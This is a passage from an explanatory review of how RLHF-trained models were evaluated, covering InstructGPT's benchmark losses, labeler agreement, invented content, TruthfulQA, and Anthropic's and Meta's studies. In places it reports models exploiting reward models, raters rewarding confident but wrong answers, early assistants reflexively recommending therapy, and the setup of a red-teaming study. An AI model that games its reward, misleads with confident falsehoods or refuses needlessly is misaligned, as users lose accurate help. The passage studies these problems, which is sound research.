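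| Test | GPT-3, 175B | SFT, 175B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 175B | PPO-ptx, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the most sensible continuation (accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% | 55.2% |

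The last column shows the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which scores 13 to 23 points below the large GPT-3 on all four tests. It also scores lower on the paper's four other ability tests that don't involve summarization, which cover pronouns, logical inference, sentiment and questions in conversation. Labelers can still prefer the small model on customers' prompts, because a model's knowledge or reading ability helps the user only if the model attempts the request.

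An outside experiment, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), found an even larger difference when it tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when given written feedback. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and an InstructGPT model of about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded only 2.5% of the time. This InstructGPT model may not be the one that OpenAI's labelers evaluated, because OpenAI said in its announcement that it had trained the versions it offered to customers by a slightly different method.

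OpenAI described its training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but were hard to bring out with a prompt. The training used less than 2% of the computing and data used for pretraining, so the company expected it to teach the model little that was new. By this account, people can find a model much more useful even though it has gained little knowledge or skill.

Some of the losses came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than reinforcement learning. On DROP, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model scored about 12 points below GPT-3, and the PPO model scored about 3 points below the SFT model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9, about the same as GPT-3's 35.3, so its loss may have come mainly from not giving answers in the expected form. The PPO model scored only 27.8 with worked examples. On SQuAD and translation, PPO caused larger losses than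 SFT had, and worked examples didn't close the gap there either.

PPO-ptx was the researchers' remedy. While training the model to earn a high reward on customers' prompts, they also continued to train it to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. The objective became

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

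The first part of the training objective is the usual reward with its KL penalty, where $\beta$ was 0.02. The second part is higher when the model gives more probability to the pretraining text, and $\gamma$, which was 27.8, sets its weight. The researchers used eight times as many pretraining examples as answers to customers' prompts.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as adding pretraining data. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it sharply lowered the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it gives the model little guidance on other kinds of text, whereas pretraining data trains the model on such text directly.

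PPO-ptx was only a partial remedy. The largest PPO-ptx model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but without worked examples it still trailed on SQuAD, DROP and translation. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

Adding pretraining text to PPO, a method called PPO-ptx, made no large difference to how often labelers preferred the model, even though the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model scored 16 points higher than the plain PPO model on SQuAD and 10 points higher on translation. Less than 3% of customers' prompts were questions about a supplied text, so labelers had few chances to notice the skills the model had lost under plain PPO.

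## Whether labelers who supplied no training data agree

In InstructGPT's main evaluation, the labelers who judged the model had also helped train it. The model could therefore have scored well by learning the tastes of about 40 contractors, such as a preference for a certain tone or layout, even if other people didn't share them. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues had people who had supplied no training data compare the models. They also measured how well a reward model trained on some labelers predicted the choices of others.

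### Held-out labelers compare the models

OpenAI hired the held-out labelers through the same vendors as its training labelers, but without the screening test for agreement with the researchers. There was therefore less reason to expect the held-out group to share the researchers' preferences.

The held-out labelers ranked the models in a similar order to the training labelers. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, for all three sizes of InstructGPT. If InstructGPT's advantage had depended on the training labelers' personal tastes, its win rate should have fallen noticeably when other people judged it.

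Comparing outputs with GPT-3's is a weak test of whether the two groups of labelers agree, since most people prefer an answer to no answer, whatever their tastes. The SFT model provides a better test because it is also trained to do what the prompt asks. Ouyang and colleagues plot both groups' preferences as win rates against the largest SFT model but give no figures for the held-out labelers in the text.

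The held-out labelers were not a sample of the public, and they probably worked from the same instructions as the training labelers. Ouyang and colleagues call the test a "preliminary experiment" and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

### Predicting other labelers' choices

For the other test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups that had supplied roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated the process with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted the left-out labelers' choices with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the training set. (The paper's appendix attaches these figures to the opposite conditions, apparently by mistake.)

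The reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance, which suggests that most of what they had learned also applied to other labelers.

Neither figure could have come close to 100%, because labelers disagree and a reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is judging it. The labelers' own agreement rate of 72.6% gives a rough idea of the ceiling. Let $q$ be the share of labelers who would choose the more popular output in a pair. The best possible prediction is right with probability $q$, and two randomly chosen labelers agree with probability

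$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If the chance that a labeler picks the response most labelers prefer is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that this chance, and so the maximum accuracy of a reward model, is about 84%. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum is 72.6%. The true maximum is probably between these two figures, provided the agreement rate comes from similar comparisons. A reward model with an accuracy of 69.6% could therefore be close to that maximum or well below it.

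All five groups belonged to the screened training team, so this test covers a narrower range of people than the one with held-out labelers. It also measures only prediction accuracy, and a quirk that reduces a reward model's accuracy only slightly can matter more once a language model learns to exploit it.

Bai and colleagues found that a language model can overfit to one reward model even when a second one comes from very similar data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then optimized a language model against one while scoring its answers with the other. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Because the researchers split the comparisons and not the labelers, differences in individual taste can't explain the gap.

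### Agreement within and between groups

Several studies report how often two people chose the same output:

| Study | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labelers with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| OpenAI's 2020 summarization study | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% |
| OpenAI's 2020 summarization study | Labelers with researchers | 77 ± 2% |
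| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

The unscreened held-out labelers agreed with each other about five percentage points more often than the screened training labelers did. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the gap. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The gap may therefore owe more to the held-out group judging easier pairs than to differences between the labelers.

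Two groups can each have high internal agreement and still disagree with each other. Suppose everyone in one group always chooses the shorter answer and everyone in the other always chooses the longer one. Agreement would then be 100% within each group and zero between them.

Similar win rates don't show that the two groups agree on individual prompts, either. If each group prefers the new model on 70 of 100 prompts, they could be choosing the same output on as few as 40 of them. The InstructGPT paper gives an agreement rate within each group, but none for pairs of one training labeler and one held-out labeler. The closest substitute is the reward models' accuracy in predicting the preferences of labelers left out of their training data, but those labelers all came from the training team.

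### Agreement with researchers and between raters

The 77% in the summarization study comes from comparisons between summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, the type of comparison the researchers had labeled most often. They left out cases where either person had no preference. On the evaluations behind the study's main win rates, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with each other just as often.

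When the researchers discussed comparisons among themselves, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the ordinary disagreement may therefore have come from details that one person missed, although people can also give in during discussion. Using the majority choice of three labelers instead of one labeler's choice also raised agreement with researchers, from 72% to 77%.

Bai and colleagues considered their 63% agreement rate poor. They recruited US crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept working with about 20 of the most prolific, who had supplied about 80% of the data at that stage. They chose these workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for agreement with the researchers, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. The researchers also suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons behind the figure were a poor sample, because their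 reward model did worse on them than on the full test set.

The largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because training on many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes. Labels can still be useful when agreement is low, since Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping the workers who agreed with them least did not improve their reward model.

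*Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 report on its chat models, uses a different statistic. Three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale, and *Llama 2* (2023) gives their reliability as Gwet's AC2, which corrects for agreement by chance. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) states the formula as

$$\text{AC2} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On a rating scale, two scores that are close together count as partial agreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

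Agreement among Meta's raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models they were comparing. These scores are on a different scale from the 73% and 63% figures, which are raw agreement rates not corrected for chance. Two people choosing between two outputs would agree half the time by chance if they picked each equally often, so 73% becomes 0.46 after correction and 63% becomes 0.26. Even the converted figures aren't strictly comparable with Meta's, because Meta's seven-point scale allows partial agreement and a simple choice doesn't. In *Clarify User Expertise*, people who rated conversations on five-point scales reached 0.52 to 0.87.

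Inter-rater reliability was at the lower end of Meta's range when two models were about equally good, as with the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and higher when one model clearly won. Comparisons of a base model with an RLHF model should therefore produce more agreement than comparisons of two similar assistants, even if the same people judge both. Agreement also depends on the type of task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), raters agreed more on an image-generation task with an external target for comparison than on two open-ended tasks.

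### A wider range of people

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, a more varied group than developers' labeling teams. They recruited the participants through the online platform Prolific and designed two of the samples to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States by age, sex and ethnicity. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023.

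Participants wrote their own prompts, so unlike OpenAI's labelers, they didn't have to infer what the prompt's writer wanted. Up to four models replied to the opening prompt, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made a reply good. They told the models to reply in 50 words or fewer so that length would affect the ratings less.

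Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were on a scale from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged 86 to 89 with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. That quality averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26, so about two-thirds of participants scored it between 28 and 80.

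These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the difference. Participants' backgrounds also somewhat affected which topics they raised, although people from a range of groups raised every topic.

PRISM did not compare models before and after RLHF, so it can't show whether its participants would have preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. It does suggest that the InstructGPT result is most likely to hold on uncontested questions, because people with different backgrounds mostly want answers that are accurate, well written and helpful, and InstructGPT's clearest advantage was that it attempted what the prompt asked. The choice of labelers probably matters more on contested questions, which were uncommon in Ouyang and colleagues'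 test set, where 11.2% of prompts asked for opinions and 0.8% for a moral judgment. Agreement between OpenAI's two groups of labelers is therefore weak evidence about how other people would rate the model's answers on religion or abortion.

All of PRISM's participants spoke English, and the sample leaned toward people who were white, Western and educated. Including the British and American samples made the data as a whole more Western.

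A broader sample of labelers also doesn't settle how to combine conflicting preferences. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no single model can suit everyone. They suggest that developers could give more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group, or build models that adapt to different groups' preferences.

### Errors that raters share

Held-out labelers can show that a model has learned the habits of particular people, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake that most raters make, because they will usually make it too.

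Suppose three raters each approve 20% of a model's wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, any two raters agree on 68% of the wrong answers, and a majority approves only about 10%. If all three approve the same wrong answers, they always agree, and the majority approves 20%. Each rater is equally accurate in both cases, but agreement is higher when they share their mistakes. Adding raters or using new ones would help only with the independent mistakes.

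Bai and colleagues told Anthropic's crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, although opening a link would have exposed the error. New raters working in the same way would probably have made the same choice, so a reward model trained on one group could predict the other group's choices well and still reward invented links.

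A second group of labelers working under the same time pressure in OpenAI's 2019 summarization study might also have ended up choosing copied sentences. Detecting errors that hurried raters share requires known correct answers or judges with much more time. Wen and colleagues later used correct answers to check the judgments of time-limited raters.

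## Factual accuracy and invented content, as people rated them

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but a clear, relevant answer can still be wrong, so Ouyang and colleagues also had people check truthfulness in two ways. Labelers marked outputs that contained invented information, and evaluators rated answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both tests. However, it invented information more often than the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model did, and its gain on the misconception questions was smaller than the paper's introduction suggested.

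### Invented content in closed-domain tasks

In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied article, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark whether each output on these tasks contained anything made up. The labelers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's.

The SFT model invented content less often than GPT-3 or InstructGPT. A chart published with OpenAI's announcement gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT, combining all three model sizes. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The two figures may cover different versions of the RLHF model, PPO and PPO-ptx.

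By the chart's figures, SFT lowered the rate of invented content by about 34 percentage points, and InstructGPT's rate was about nine points higher than the SFT model's. With the paper's figure of 21% for InstructGPT, the difference is 13 points. In either case, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the SFT model.

Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. PPO started from a model that had been trained much less on the example answers than the SFT baseline, and that model may already have made up more content. The training instructions, which put helpfulness first, could also have led the reward model to score a fuller answer above a strictly faithful one.

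Length is another possible cause, because labelers marked whole outputs. If each statement has the same independent chance $p$ of being invented, an output with $n$ statements contains at least one invention with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each statement independently has a 2% chance of being invented, the chance that an output contains at least one invented statement is 7.8% for four statements and 16.6% for nine. Two models with the same rate of invention per statement could therefore differ about as much as SFT and InstructGPT did. RLHF made summaries longer in OpenAI's 2020 study, and if it also lengthened InstructGPT's outputs, some of the increase in invented content may come from the extra length.

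Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size, even though their instructions put truthfulness first. Closed-domain tasks were too rare to affect that preference much. Among the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset, 4.2% asked for a summary, 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text and 1.9% asked the model to extract information. These add up to 8.7%, or 15.3% if rewriting also counts as closed-domain.

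### What a closed-domain rating can detect

Labelers can check a closed-domain output against its source, as they could with the summaries in OpenAI's 2020 study. But a low rate of invented content on such tasks is weak evidence of what the model does when it has to rely on its own knowledge.

The closed-domain rate leaves out content invented in response to prompts that supply no text. In one of the paper's examples, InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that some experts believe doing so helps the brain come out of an altered state, offered two more theories, then said there was no hard scientific evidence for any of them. Under the labelers' evaluation instructions, a truthful output should reject a false premise, but this answer wouldn't count toward the closed-domain rate. Open questions were more common among the customer prompts than summaries,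 extraction and questions about a supplied text combined.

Even within closed-domain tasks, keeping to the source is different from being accurate. The labeler should mark a correct date as invented if the article omitted it, but should not mark a mistake the model repeated from the article. A summary can also mislead by leaving out an important qualification. A yes-or-no mark treats one invented detail the same as a wholly invented paragraph.

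GPT-3's 41% probably includes many outputs in which the model continued the text instead of attempting the task, and a continuation contains material that isn't in the prompt. Part of the improvement after SFT may therefore have come from the model following the instruction and stopping, rather than from handling facts more accurately.

Raters also disagree about some kinds of error more than others. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) distinguishes extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in the source, from intrinsic errors, which distort information that is. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test looked for both kinds in summaries, 100 of which received three sets of annotations. Agreement was 0.56 for extrinsic errors and 0.19 for intrinsic ones on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

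Whether a summary is judged distorted can depend heavily on the reader, even when every reader has the source. The paraphrasing models in OpenAI's 2019 study often distorted the source by swapping names. InstructGPT's closed-domain measure focuses on added information, which raters identify more consistently than distortion.

### Misconceptions and the TruthfulQA ratings

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions meant to elicit popular falsehoods, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Evaluators judge whether an answer is informative as well as truthful, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would never say anything false.

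Human raters judged the PPO models' answers truthful and informative more often than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant" and show it in a chart, but don't state its size in the text. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Labelers reportedly preferred this small InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, but its training did not make it more truthful on this test.

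Some of the benchmark's questions were chosen because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage against almost any other model. On the remaining questions, the PPO models' lead was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to say "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The PPO models then tended to decline when they might otherwise have stated a falsehood, and GPT-3 did this less reliably. Declining raises a model's truthfulness score even if the model gives no more correct answers, so that score should always be reported with one for informativeness.

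Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the preprint's introduction that, overall, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the NeurIPS conference version they wrote only "more often". In both versions they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the benchmark's automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains.

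The doubling therefore probably came from an automatic metric. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-3 scores 0.224 on TruthfulQA, SFT scores 0.206 and InstructGPT scores 0.413, 1.8 times GPT-3's score. In its announcement, OpenAI describes TruthfulQA as one of the existing metrics it used, and mentions human evaluation separately, for customers' prompts. The human ratings are the better evidence, and they support a modest improvement.

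If the automatic scores at least rank the models correctly, SFT did not improve truthfulness on TruthfulQA, but RLHF did. On closed-domain tasks, SFT brought the improvement, and the RLHF model lost part of it. These results are compatible because a model can learn to stay within a supplied article and still repeat a myth it learned in pretraining.

By contrast, Li and colleagues found in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) that RLHF lowered truthfulness on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. This test was also scored automatically, without human raters. Multiple-choice answers also don't show what a model would write in its own words, or whether a reader would notice the mistake.

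### Confident wording and missed errors

Human ratings of truthfulness depend on whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much an answer's tone affects whether they do.

Hosking and his co-authors had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. To vary the tone, they told the models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" in one version and "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in another. Crowdworkers from Prolific, who couldn't see these instructions, looked for errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully annotated 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

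The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals. An answer is inconsistent if it misrepresents information from the prompt, so the inconsistency column is close to a closed-domain rating.

| Tone requested | Factual errors (crowd / authors) | Inconsistencies (crowd / authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% |
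| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors as the tone became more confident, while the authors found more. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the authors' rate for cautious answers, but at only about one-eleventh of it for assertive answers. They also reported far fewer inconsistencies than the authors did, although they could check the answers against the prompt.

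The crowdworkers had little time to check facts. Their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read the prompt and both answers, check each answer for seven kinds of error, and give each an overall score.

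Hosking and colleagues annotated few answers for each tone. Their percentages are consistent with 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 with no requested tone and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With so few answers, the apparent rise in real errors could be due to chance, and so could the difference between assertive answers and those with no requested tone. The contrast between cautious and assertive answers is better supported, because the crowd's error rate was 5 percentage points below the researchers' for cautious answers and 22 points below for assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. They could presumably tell which answers were assertive, and may have checked those more carefully.

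Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so their lower rate of real errors doesn't show that asking for caution made the models' individual claims more accurate.

Another experiment in the study suggests that raters' general impression of an answer affects their judgment of its facts. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. This made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in the swapped answers.

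### Whether preference training rewards confidence

If raters overlook factual errors, a reward model trained on their preferences will learn little about avoiding them. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in answers and another score the answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of marked error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. The regression can't measure the effect of errors that the first group missed.

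When workers checked a list of errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected the errors more closely. This may have helped in the InstructGPT evaluation, where labelers checked each output for invented information before ranking the outputs, a reminder that labelers don't get when they only pick a favorite.

Answers that sounded more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters may reward a confident tone, or good answers may sound confident because they are clear and complete. If raters do reward the tone itself, RLHF would tend to make models more assertive whether or not they became more accurate.

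The study offers some preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models sound more assertive. At a given quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been through RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least assertive. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, but without the repeated reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs that Meta used.

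This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models came from different companies and differed in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning data, any of which could affect their tone. Llama 2 also responded more strongly to the instructions about tone, so it may have been better at adopting a requested style rather than more assertive by default. Without any instruction about tone, it responded to a question about how to make sloe gin by warning that doing so might be illegal and pointing to alternatives on the market. Hosking and colleagues recommend repeating the test with equivalent base models.

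RLHF could also make a model more cautious, depending on the labelers' instructions. OpenAI asked labelers to reward uncertainty, which may explain why InstructGPT hedged too much.

If OpenAI's labelers also missed some invented content, the true closed-domain rates were higher than the published ones, and the gap may have been larger for whichever model sounded more confident. OpenAI trained and supervised its labelers more closely than is usual for crowdworkers, so they may not have missed invented content at the same rate as the raters in Hosking's experiment.

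### Longer answers with more errors

Counting the correct and incorrect facts in an answer is more informative than marking the whole answer as wrong, but it takes a lot of work, and researchers often automate it. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used an automatic measure, FActScore, to study how each stage of training affects factual accuracy. They chose it partly because it correlates strongly with human judgments, but their main results contain no human ratings.

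The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 70B with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers, then with DPO. The SFT model scored its own answers to produce the preference pairs, so the experiment tests preference training in general rather than training on human preferences. For comparison, they included Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained on human preferences. Each model wrote short biographies of 183 people, and the share correct is the average across biographies.

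| Llama 2 70B version | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |
| SFT and DPO, both adapted for factuality | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

DPO added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones to the average biography, which also became 22% longer. Most of the extra errors came with the extra length. If the longer biographies had kept the SFT model's proportion of wrong facts, they would have contained about 33.3 wrong facts, so only about 1.7 of the extra errors came from a higher proportion. GPT-4 still preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 73% of the time on a general instruction-following test.

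Conclusions about accuracy can depend on the measure used. On fact-based requests from that general test, DPO raised the share of stated facts that were correct from 38.6% to 41.6%, but also the number of wrong facts per answer from 29.0 to 34.6.

Llama 2 Chat produced the most incorrect facts and the lowest share of correct ones. This is consistent with training on human preferences reducing accuracy, but Meta applied both SFT and RLHF to the base model, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

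SFT doubled the number of wrong facts in the biographies, but OpenAI's SFT model invented much less than GPT-3 in closed-domain tasks. Lin and colleagues propose an explanation that fits both results. A human-written answer may contain facts the model never learned, and training on such answers can teach it to state things it doesn't know. In a closed-domain task, the prompt supplies the facts, so the model can give a similar answer without inventing any.

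They found some support for this in a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B. They gave the model retrieved documents, which made its biographies more accurate, and then trained the version without documents on those biographies. The resulting model was slightly less accurate than one trained on biographies written without documents (35.7% against 37.9%). Accuracy dropped much further, to 23.5%, when they used DPO with the document-based biographies as the preferred answers and the others as the rejected answers.

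The factuality-adapted version of the larger model differed from the standard version in both stages of training. In SFT, answers from the base model replaced the human answers to factual questions. DPO included additional pairs in which the preferred answer had a higher share of verified facts. The adapted model made 28.5 errors per biography, compared with 35.0 after standard training, and stated slightly more correct facts. GPT-4 preferred it to the standard DPO model 51.2% of the time, so it appears to have followed instructions about as well. For a little-known actress, it wrote a shorter biography with fewer wrong details.

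## Chat models evaluated by their developers

Anthropic, a team from Fudan University and ByteDance, and Alibaba's Qwen team each had people compare one of its own models before and after RLHF, and all three reported that people preferred the later version. The best-known figures from Meta and OpenAI come from comparisons between finished assistants, so they can reflect differences in size, data or pretraining as well as RLHF.

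### Anthropic's assistant at seven sizes

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and had crowdworkers compare models in live conversation. At each turn, two models replied to the worker's message, the worker chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each model therefore had to follow on from some of the other's replies, which may have narrowed the gap between a strong model and a weak one. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, with the 52-billion-parameter context-distilled model as the reference.

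Each RLHF model started from a context-distilled model, so this comparison measures what RLHF added to that model. These models had no SFT stage, and SFT might have produced some of the same gain.

RLHF improved small models as well as large ones, even though nearly all the comparisons used in training came from the 52-billion-parameter models. At each size, the RLHF model outscored the context-distilled model by about the same number of Elo points. As with InstructGPT, the small models lost accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reading after RLHF, even though crowdworkers preferred them. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before on these tests when given no worked examples, and about the same when given some.

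The comparison may have favored the RLHF models because it didn't use top-p sampling, a common method that keeps out odd word choices by restricting a model to its most probable next tokens. Bai and colleagues dropped it for every model after finding that people preferred the RLHF models' replies without it. The context-distilled models might have scored higher with it.

Crowdworkers judged harmlessness in a separate task, in which they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful of two replies. Models trained only on helpfulness data were far easier to provoke than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which remained very helpful. Earlier versions had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought this happened because workers always picked the more harmful reply, so the models learned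 what to avoid but saw few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives helpful, honest answers. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this result may not represent performance on real tasks.

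### Repeated rounds of feedback

The researchers trained most of the study's models on about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The compared replies came from the context-distilled model or from rejection sampling, in which the model generates several replies (usually 16) and the reward model selects the best. The researchers then let crowdworkers chat with RLHF models for about five weeks. Roughly once a week, they retrained the reward model and the RLHF models on the workers' new choices and gave the workers the new versions. This process added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

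The purpose was to give the reward model more examples of very good replies, because its predictions become less reliable at high scores. Choosing between good replies is also harder. The final reward model predicted workers' choices with 74% accuracy on replies from the original models, 70% on replies from rejection sampling and 67% on replies from the RLHF models.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models that had been through the weekly rounds. Those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter models that differed only in their comparison data. One learned from 44,000 of the original comparisons, and the other from an equally large set split evenly between the original data, rejection sampling and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture. The test shows that collecting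 comparisons from improved models helps, but not how much the weekly rounds contributed by themselves, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling.

Bai and colleagues also did not keep the group of workers fixed, and they think its quality probably improved over the project. The workers who judged the models were supplying training data at the same time, and the researchers added the evaluation comparisons to the training set too. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from a closer fit to these workers' tastes.

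The Elo scores also provide a check on the reward model. If it predicts choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference $\Delta r$ in reward should correspond to an Elo difference of

$$\Delta\text{Elo} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\Delta r \approx 174\,\Delta r$$

so a reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Crowdworkers' preference for the models did rise considerably during RLHF, but their Elo scores did not match what the rewards predicted. The researchers traced a significant part of the mismatch to a shift in the data. As in OpenAI's 2020 study, the reward alone was not a reliable measure of how much people would like the result.

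### Honest answers without fact-checking

Anthropic's crowdworkers checked few facts, as their preference for responses with broken links suggests. Bai and colleagues did not focus on truthfulness in the study. They thought methods other than human feedback alone might produce it better.

The reward model, which was trained only on these workers' choices, showed a related weakness. The researchers tested it on pairs of answers that they had written to illustrate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose the right answer in 86% of them. In three pairs, it confidently preferred a misleading answer that was thorough and sophisticated in tone to one that admitted ignorance. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. The model strongly preferred an answer that gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538) to one that said "I don't know the answer"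 and suggested a web search.

Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer. The reward model had trained only on text from language models, so it may have failed because the example was unfamiliar. The failure would still matter if a language model learned to write in that style during RLHF. RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's large models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but Li and colleagues later found the opposite with other models.

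### Attacks on plain, prompted and RLHF models

Anthropic also studied what happens when people try to make a model misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 US crowdworkers attack models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size there were four types:

- **Plain**: a base model with one example conversation in its prompt.
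- **Prompted**: a base model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, or a context-distilled version of it.
- **Rejection sampling**: the prompted model, with a reward model choosing the two least harmful of 16 replies.
- **RLHF**: the prompted model after reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

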